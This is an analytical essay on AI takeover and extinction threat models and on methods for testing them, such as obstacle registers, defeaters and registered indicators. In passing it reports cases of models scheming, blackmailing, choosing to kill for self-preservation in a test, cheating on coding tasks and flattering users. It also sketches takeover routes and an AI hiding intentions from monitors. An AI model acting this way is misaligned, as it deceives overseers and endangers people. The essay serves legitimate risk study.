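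The book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every part of an AI's network directly. They prefer to compare training to upbringing. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

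Both sides could test this part of the dispute now by predicting how a model with known training data will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers hardly any such evidence. They ask for predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that asking to see the superintelligence itself would be unreasonable.

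Yudkowsky and Soares also say in their book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do the same. This comparison makes their objection look a little stronger than it is, because we have long experience of colleagues and nobody selected this one for seeming generous. But if friendly behaviour is almost no evidence about an AI's goals, Yudkowsky and Soares need to base their claims about those goals on some other observation.

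### Six kinds of bad behaviour

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviour that they say their theory predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried blackmail.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
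- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that such chatbot behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. This reply has the same weakness they find in the book. People have lied, flattered, blackmailed and murdered, so nearly anything a chatbot does will resemble something a person has done. Unless Barnett and colleagues say in advance what an inhuman motive would look like, they can attribute any behaviour to "human drives". In a forum discussion of their essay, one reader added that it hardly matters whether the motives are called human, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish aims could also be a disaster.

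If bad behaviour is evidence for a theory, good behaviour must be evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives the alien-goals theory a 50% chance, thinks the models are as likely to behave badly as well, and would raise the theory to 60% if they behaved badly. She must then lower it to 40% if they behave well, because the two results have to average to her original 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendliness is "not very much evidence", which is consistent with this rule, but the evidence from millions of friendly conversations should then accumulate.

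Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They call the theory untestable, but they also say it most naturally predicts that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. Otherwise, the fact that we rarely catch such plots is no evidence against the theory.

Both sides could cite the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, as evidence for their view. Yudkowsky and Soares could attribute the attack to an alien drive to finish the task, while their critics could attribute it to corner-cutting, which they already count among the plausible risks of AI.

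### Hard to check and false

The claim in the book's title would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and everyone survived. But that test would come too late to help people decide whether to build one.

The difficulty of checking the claim that AI would take over is no reason to believe that it wouldn't. That is equally hard to check, because any observation that supported it would count against the original claim. Great confidence in a claim that can't be checked is a better reason for suspicion, and this applies to Yudkowsky and Soares as well as to people who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

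Another reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical. On this view, the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and when researchers produce it earlier, sceptics dismiss the demonstration as artificial. Logical arguments can still be checked for false premises or conclusions that don't follow. For example, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that AI agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Even if such a theorem were flawless, experiments would be needed to determine whether real AI systems meet its assumptions.

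### The first try that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific reason for discounting evidence from today's models. They distinguish the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the later period when it could do both. They argue that developers can test their safety measures only in the earlier period, but the measures have to work on the first try in the later one.

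Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. They add that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company kept finding and patching faults.

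Yudkowsky has answered a similar objection with invented numbers. Suppose 24 things change between the stage where people survive a failure and the stage where they don't. Researchers notice 12 of them from early signs and think of 6 more, which they deliberately create and study. The other 6 come as a surprise, a third of the safety measures fail, and Yudkowsky concludes that everyone dies.

That depends on whether all the measures have to work or just one. Suppose there are six, each with a two-thirds chance of working despite the surprises, independently of the others. The chance of success is 9% if all six have to work and 99.9% if any one is enough. The second figure is too high if the measures share a weakness, as the reactor pumps did. For example, an AI that had learned to hide its intentions might get past several monitors at once.

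Each new generation of AI is a smaller version of this leap, so it provides some evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if safety measures developed on weak models kept working on several much stronger generations, even when an AI had a real chance to escape control. Their critics should become less confident if the measures tended to fail together with each new generation, or if AI systems pursued power for months without anyone asking them to. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes this evidence less clear.

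### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be. These systems beat the best people at tasks that bring power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith split the argument into premises and put a probability on each.

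Soares reviewed the report and gave his own figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which also contains Carlsmith's replies. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
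| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

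Soares's figures multiply to 69%. Carlsmith explained why his were lower. On premise 3, he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from everyone losing power. He would have added a percentage point or two to the total for catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

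He also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. Low and high inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, and raising premise 5 alone from 40% to 80% would have been enough. He had already considered raising the probability of premise 5 in his replies to Soares, because a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to lose control than he had allowed.

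Events can strengthen or weaken each premise separately. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so 80% looks low for premise 2. A reader who treats the first two premises as settled gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%, without changing her estimates for the other four. If AI had stalled, or if companies had found little use for agents, the argument would now look much weaker. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated the premises as claims closer to what researchers can observe. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Models that suspect they are being tested are good evidence for at least part of this claim.

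Soares's total in the table is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and their disagreement over premises 3 and 5 accounts for a factor of five. On premise 5, Carlsmith expects smaller disasters to come first and people to react to them, as countries like the United States did when they used less nuclear power after nuclear accidents. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and predicted that even COVID-19 would not lead them to ban risky research on viruses.

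A trillion-dollar AI disaster from which people recovered would count against the first of Soares's claims, and the response to it would test the second. But the absence of such a disaster would fit his view as well as the view that AI is safe. He says he would give people much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070. He also sees some hope in narrow systems that could design world-saving technology without planning in a general way, though he doesn't expect anyone to build them.

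### When multiplying misleads

John Mueller estimated the chance of nuclear terrorism by multiplying twenty stages at 50% each, the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". The standard example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

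One win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but the stages were clearly correlated, since a candidate who survives three of them is probably a better campaigner than people thought.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% came about in the same way. With something near 50% at each stage, the answer depends on how many stages there are and which side has to pass them:

| How the author sets out the argument, with every stage at 50% | Chance of catastrophe |
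|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs all six stages | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe needs all three stages | 12.5% |
| Survival needs all three stages | 87.5% |
| Survival needs all six stages | 98.4% |

Carlsmith anticipated this problem and redid his estimate with three premises instead of six. He assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and got almost the same total, 4.6%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Soares's estimate was 77% with three premises, eight points higher than with six.

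In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith points out that some events do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, is tiny, and it would be silly to call that estimate a fallacy. So a reader has to look at the particular list of conditions, and two checks help.

The first is to suppose that a stage fails and ask whether the outcome could happen anyway. Soares sketches an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three. If they had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition was not met, the total would be about 46%. His own list is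 less open to this objection, because nearly any takeover story needs capable AI and a general loss of human power. Premise 2 is the most open to it, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity.

The second check is whether the later probabilities are actually conditional on the earlier premises. For premise 5, a reader can imagine that AI systems which are very hard to make safe are already in wide use and have just done a trillion dollars of damage. If 40% then seems too low, the estimate in the table is probably too low.

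Someone who alleges a "multiple-stage fallacy" without identifying a faulty stage can dismiss any low estimate, however careful. Soares did better by giving a figure for every premise, which lets readers see what he would have to be right about.

### Obstacles the stories leave out

The critic James Fodor thinks that takeover scenarios mostly ignore practical difficulties. He concentrates on three:

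- **Science.** The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress. More thinking may therefore help less than the scenarios assume.
- **Weapons.** The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. New weapons need factories, materials and repeated tests as well as intelligence.
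- **Persuasion.** Leaders such as Napoleon won followers partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video may lack. If it pays people instead, governments can freeze the money.

These obstacles are real, but they may be smaller than the numbers suggest. The fifteen-year figure comes from one peacetime programme, and in 1940 an American company built the first P-51 Mustang, a much simpler fighter, in about four months. A very capable designer might also need fewer tests, though it is unclear how many fewer, and scenario authors seldom give a figure.

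In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the standard argument. One is that people owe most of their power to society rather than to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person therefore shouldn't be able to invent a new superweapon alone. A very large number of such systems working together might, and Grace lists the total amount of AI thinking as a separate unknown.

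For each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap matters, and readers can now check some of these descriptions. In 2022 she wrote that if the forces pushing AI towards having goals were weak, demand would be mostly for tools like GPT and DALL-E, which transform an input without pursuing a goal. Agents have since become a major product, so this gap now seems to matter less. She also described a world in which AI systems have no private fortunes and their earnings go to their human owners, which is still broadly true.

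Some of her other descriptions would match what people observe up to the moment of a takeover. For example, she suggests that AI trained to care about what people care about might pretty much do so, "as far as we can tell". An AI hiding its goals would give the same impression, so her sceptical claim is as hard to refute as the fear she is answering.

### A route that nobody wrote down

Defenders of takeover scenarios often respond to such obstacles by saying that a superintelligence need not use the route in the scenario. This is a fair reply when the obstacle blocks only one route. Proving that microscopic robots are impossible, for example, wouldn't rule out a takeover by hacking. Defenders also argue that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess computer without predicting its moves. But the beginner is confident because chess computers have beaten people in thousands of games, and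 there is no such record for takeovers.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith asked which technologies would be dangerous enough for an AI takeover. Soares named unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics. Carlsmith had said that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without the first three, although he thought the largest group of dangers might be those nobody has thought of.

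Believing in unknown routes doesn't have to make a claim untestable. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that some workable route to a takeover exists. Experts then list ten routes, and careful study rules out all ten. Her new estimate depends on how likely she thought the list was to include a workable route, if there was one:

| Chance that the list would include a workable route | Her estimate after all ten fail |
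|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% |

In the last row, no study of any list could change her mind. An author shields a scenario from testing by moving to that row only after somebody finds a flaw in the story. The author first offers the story as evidence that a takeover could happen, then calls it only an illustration. But readers who found a takeover more believable because of the story must find a takeover less believable when they learn of the flaw.

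Some obstacles also apply to every route, including those nobody has thought of. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people still make the chips, run the power stations and repair both. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, whatever weapon it had used. To keep running, it would first need robots that could do those jobs, and people would probably notice an industry large enough to build them. This obstacle protects us better from sudden extinction than from a takeover, though, because an AI that controlled people could keep them at work.

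### RAND's attempt to refute itself

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. One such scenario would be enough, although the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute. The team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction and did not assess whether it would try.

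They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** There are more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of them, the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They couldn't rule this route out.
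- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The third result went against the team's own hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls it "a potential falsification", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. (Despite the headline, the study was a written analysis, and nobody played the AI.)

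The team also identified four things an AI would need on any of these routes. It would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. This list is probably more useful than the conclusion about any single weapon, because researchers can look for each item separately.

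Few writers on either side have stated so clearly what would prove them wrong, or reported possible counterevidence when they found it. The study still has a large gap. It mostly assessed the three routes separately, even though, according to The Sociable, the report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods. In Scientific American, Vermeer also argues that nobody should halt AI development over so uncertain a risk. The study can't support that argument on its own, since it didn't examine how likely an AI is to try any of these routes.

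In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Readers asked the Observatory to name a fourth, and one complained that it had offered no concrete example.

The Observatory's other objection is better. It is that conquerors seldom kill everyone, and an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered. That figure greatly understates what the conquest took, because a large German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days. But the objection still means that RAND's results provide little evidence about a takeover, which could leave nearly everyone alive.

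The Existential Risk Observatory admits that its account of how AI might gain control is speculative and says that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove it. If so, a study that found every route to control blocked would give the Observatory little reason to change its mind.

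## Methods for making takeover scenarios easier to refute

Authors can use at least eight methods to make a takeover scenario testable. Some help them find obstacles and routes they missed, and others have them state in advance what would count against the scenario. Hardly anyone has tested whether these methods make scenarios more accurate, and people can game all of them.

One of the eight steps, for example, is that AI systems stop depending on human workers for power, chips and repair. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon stop running.

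### Stating the step so that it could be wrong

A scenario written in vague terms cannot be usefully checked later. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions of loss of control over AI and found that the definitions differ even on whether people could regain control. They warn that without a usable definition, people may raise false alarms over minor incidents and misjudge real early warnings.

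"AI no longer needs us" has the same problem. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a clearer version. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died, which would require it to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

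An author could date one step of a takeover scenario by writing, "By the end of 2036, AI systems and their machines could keep running and multiplying if no human did any work." Nobody can observe this directly unless everyone stops working, so the author also needs to specify signs that would appear earlier.

### A register of obstacles

Engineering projects keep registers of what could go wrong. An obstacle register would list what could stop the harm, and somebody other than the scenario's author would keep it. It might work like this:

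1. The author gives the keeper the step without the story around it.
2. The keeper asks people who do the relevant jobs, such as grid operators and chip engineers, what would stop it. An inverted pre-mortem is one way to ask.
3. For each obstacle, the keeper records a probability that it will be overcome and a sign that would show this.
4. The author can reply to an entry but can't delete it.

Most of the obstacles below come from Cotra and Lee. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on AI having overcome the obstacles above it.

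| Obstacle | Chance of overcoming it by the end of 2036 | Sign that AI has overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots lack the hands and touch for delicate work | 65% | A robot fits and wires a part it has never seen before |
| Robots wear out quickly, and people repair them | 80% | Robots run a repair shop for other robots |
| Human crews keep power stations and grids working | 90% | A large power station runs for a year with no worker on site |
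| Much of the knowledge in chip factories is unwritten | 80% | A factory starts a new production line without experienced engineers |
| There are too few robots | 60% | Factories make 10 million general-purpose robots a year |
| Small jobs are scattered around the world | 70% | Mines and repair crews on several continents work without people |

These probabilities multiply to 16%. The estimate should also allow for routes that avoid the whole list. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. If such routes have a 5% chance of working when the robots fail, the total is about 20%.

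A register also shows which facts would settle an entry. Cotra thinks people already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, it will pass 10 million a year after ten years. She thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so the fifth obstacle could be removed just in time. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. His evidence is a company whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't, although the company has grown a lot.

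Nobody seems to have tested whether an outside keeper finds more real obstacles than the author would. Two keepers working separately could estimate how many they have missed with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one lists 20 obstacles, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second keeper found half of the first keeper's obstacles, so her 15 are probably about half of the total, which would then be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. If the keepers have similar backgrounds, they will overlook the same things, and more obstacles will be missing than this estimate suggests.

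The main drawback is that this takes up experts' time. A keeper who wants the step to look impossible can also split one obstacle into five and give each a 50% chance, as in the arguments about nuclear terrorism. Another problem is that an author can choose a friendly keeper. Jackson and colleagues report a rule from their workshop that would help with this, that an organisation shouldn't audit developers to whom it also provides services.

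### Listing the reasons a claim might fail

An obstacle is a fact about the world, but a claim can also fail because the evidence for it is bad. Safety engineers deal with both in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a defeater. In eliminative argumentation, the engineers list the defeaters and try to remove them one by one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which could apply to the claim that robots will be able to maintain power stations by 2036:

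- A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false. The robots may break down faster than they can repair each other.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Someone may have been steering the robot in the company's video.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. A robot that can maintain a new power station may be useless in one built forty years ago.

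The register would contain the first of these but probably not the other two.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards. To counter confirmation bias, it recommends measuring how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Here, the counter-case would be a full argument, with its own defeaters, that AI will still depend on human workers in 2036.

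Both suggestions are sensible, but little direct evidence shows that listing defeaters makes an argument more accurate. The list can also easily become a misleading score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that some engineers express confidence as the share of defeaters resolved, although the method doesn't define how much each one should add. An author who has resolved 3 of 6 defeaters can add 14 trivial ones, resolve them and report 17 of 20. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording why each defeater is on the list, how serious it is and what the analyst assumed, especially when somebody dismisses it.

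One rule from safety engineering doesn't suit threat models well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the main claim as unsupported until the team has dismissed every defeater (a reason to doubt the claim) or accepted it as a remaining doubt. This makes sense when a company claims that its AI is safe, because the company should have to answer the doubts. Applied to a warning, the rule would let people ignore any danger that still had one unresolved defeater. The author of a threat model can instead list the defeaters and lower the scenario's probability for each one that remains unresolved.

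### Searching the whole space of hazards

Asking experts what could stop a scenario mostly produces answers about that scenario. In a 2025 paper, Wisakanto and colleagues propose searching more systematically by adapting the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for reactors. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, assessors work through four categories: what the AI can do, what it knows, what it can act on, and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how each item could be a bottleneck, how the items interact, and what could go wrong if the AI is competent or incompetent. They trace paths forward from the AI's characteristics to harm, and backward from each harm to what would make it possible. They then give the risk as a range and write down their assumptions.

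The question about incompetence reveals a path that the worked example leaves out. An AI that wrongly believed it was ready, or did not care whether it survived, could kill everyone without having the robots it needed to keep running, and then stop a few weeks later. Cotra, by contrast, says self-sufficiency seems to be a requirement for AI to carry out human extinction, and AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* makes a similar point about transformative AI (TAI).

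A systematic search takes much longer than a discussion, and people may trust its result too much because a filled-in grid looks complete. The categories also depend on who chose them, and an assessor can fill a difficult cell with a trivial hazard. Before relying on the method, researchers could test it by giving assessors an account of a known accident with the ending removed and seeing whether they find the path to the accident.

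### Separate teams for stories and probabilities

A good story can make its author too confident. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team should write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another should estimate how likely and how costly they are. Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a catastrophe scenario.
2. It sends the scenario to a group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, who estimate its probability and the losses.
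3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figure.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb attack in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, so the insurers have no claims records to use.

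This precedent supports only half of the proposal because the exercise, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, is mainly about estimating total losses. An insurer can calculate those from the buildings and workers it covers near that corner, but it can't use the same information to estimate how likely the bomb is. The proposal's other support is a mathematical model, which Carpenter and colleagues say shows the value of keeping the two teams independent. Nobody has yet run the process and compared its estimates with later events.

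Detailed scenarios are hard for underwriters to price. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost zero, but the chance of a similar bomb somewhere in the country within ten years is much larger. The underwriters therefore have to price a class of events, and two teams can get very different answers if they define the class differently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled which details matter for the estimate.

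Experiments on unpacking suggest an easy addition. In the worked example, half the pricing team could receive only the dated sentence about 2036, while the other half reads the full story with its robot factories and empty power stations. If the first half estimates 15% and the second 40%, the difference measures how much the story raised its readers' estimates. It wouldn't show which estimate was better, but the agency should publish both.

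The process would need permanent, paid teams. Whoever pays them could influence both sides by ordering frightening scenarios or by hiring underwriters known for low figures.

### Signs registered in advance

After making an estimate, the author should commit to what would change it. A registered indicator needs a clear event, a deadline, and the probability of the event both if the claim is true and if it is false. The ratio of the first probability to the second, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the event would support the claim.

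Suppose the author registers this indicator for the worked example: "By the end of 2029, general-purpose robots will have worked for six months as the only maintenance crew in a commercial factory, without anyone repairing them or steering them remotely." If AI is going to be self-sufficient by 2036, robots should probably be this good by 2029, so the author gives the indicator an 80% chance. If AI is not going to be self-sufficient by 2036, she gives it 20%, because robots might manage one factory and still fail elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4.

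The author's starting estimate was 20%. Imagine 100 possible futures:

| | Sign appears by the end of 2029 | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is self-sufficient by the end of 2036 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| AI isn't self-sufficient by then | 16 | 64 | 80 |

If the sign appears, the real future is one of the 32 in the first column, and AI becomes self-sufficient in half of them. The estimate rises to 50%. If the sign doesn't appear, AI becomes self-sufficient in only 4 of the remaining 68, so the estimate falls to 6%. The same calculation in odds is

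odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives 1 to 1, which is 50%.

People who agree on the likelihood ratio can still disagree more after seeing the evidence. The first and last rows of this table use invented starting points close to Cotra's and Lee's views:

| Starting estimate | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
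| 55% | 83% | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 3% | 11% | 1% |

If the sign appears, the gap between the first and last readers grows from 52 points to 72, even though both move in the same direction. If it doesn't appear, the gap shrinks to about 23 points.

The author should also say when she would give up the step. Suppose she registers a second sign, that by the end of 2031 an advanced chip factory will run for three months with nobody inside. She gives it a 70% chance if AI is going to be self-sufficient by 2036 and 10% otherwise. If both signs fail to appear, her estimate falls to 2%. She could then commit to these rules:

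- If both signs are missing at the end of 2031, she drops the step from every scenario that ends by 2036.
- If the robot crews appear but people still do the work in chip factories, she revises the step so that AI directs human workers instead of replacing them.

Both rules depend on what people observe rather than on her estimate, because an estimate is easier to adjust. For example, the 2% assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether the step will happen. But bad robot hands could prevent both signs. The second missing sign would then add less evidence, and the estimate should stay closer to 6%. An author who had promised to give up below 3% could use this argument to keep going.

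Dropping the step would remove the version of the takeover scenario in which an AI that wants to survive kills everyone before 2037, but it wouldn't refute the whole scenario.

Indicators are easy to register but hard to write well. An author can cheat by choosing indicators that have nearly happened already, or by registering twenty and later mentioning only the six that appeared. An outsider should therefore hold the list and publish every result. The two registered probabilities prevent an author from claiming afterwards that a missing indicator means nothing.

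### What the Brier score can measure

If an author registers enough signs, other people can score her with a simple version of the Brier score from the US intelligence agencies' tournament:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The tournament itself counted both possible outcomes of each question, which doubles every score.)

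Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to look tough-minded, her expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

The score is not very informative until it covers many forecasts. The author's numbers imply a 32% chance that the first sign appears and a 22% chance that the second does. If only the first appears, she scores about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% both times. Two results can't show whether she is a bad forecaster or was unlucky. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%.

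The score is nearly useless for forecasts of the takeover itself. There will be at most one result, and if the takeover happens, people may be unable to score the forecasts. As long as it doesn't happen, the lowest forecast gets the best score, whether or not it was reasonable. The score also changes very little with errors about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% expects a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible expects 0.01.

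Accurate predictions of early signs should slightly raise our trust in an author's later claims. But, as with *AI 2027*, a forecast about robots in 2029 can be right for reasons unrelated to whether AI systems will want to take over.

### Getting opponents to choose the test

An author who chooses her own indicators tends to choose ones she expects to pass. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

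*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial on AI risk, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. The researchers asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and more careful ones on four.

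Views hardly moved:

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even some of this movement had other causes. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

One of the questions most useful for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points. The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI share human goals, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies, or AI systems actually seeking power.

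Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with an equally informative example. A concerned person starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. These figures imply that she gives the event a 25% chance if catastrophe is avoided and a 5% chance if it isn't. The event would therefore be quite strong evidence against catastrophe, but it is unlikely to happen.

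The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which suggests that they had listened and weren't just being stubborn. One reader argued in the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that if a long argument fails to move people chosen for their forecasting record, the argument probably isn't good enough. The failure to persuade them is some evidence against the concerned side, but their record comes mostly from questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about 2100. The study measured agreement, and nobody can yet say who was more accurate.

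The method also takes a lot of work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants can game it by rejecting any crux that might go against them, or by changing their estimates to match their friends'. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers had changed their minds, though the researchers think people mostly treat such changes as a sign of new information.

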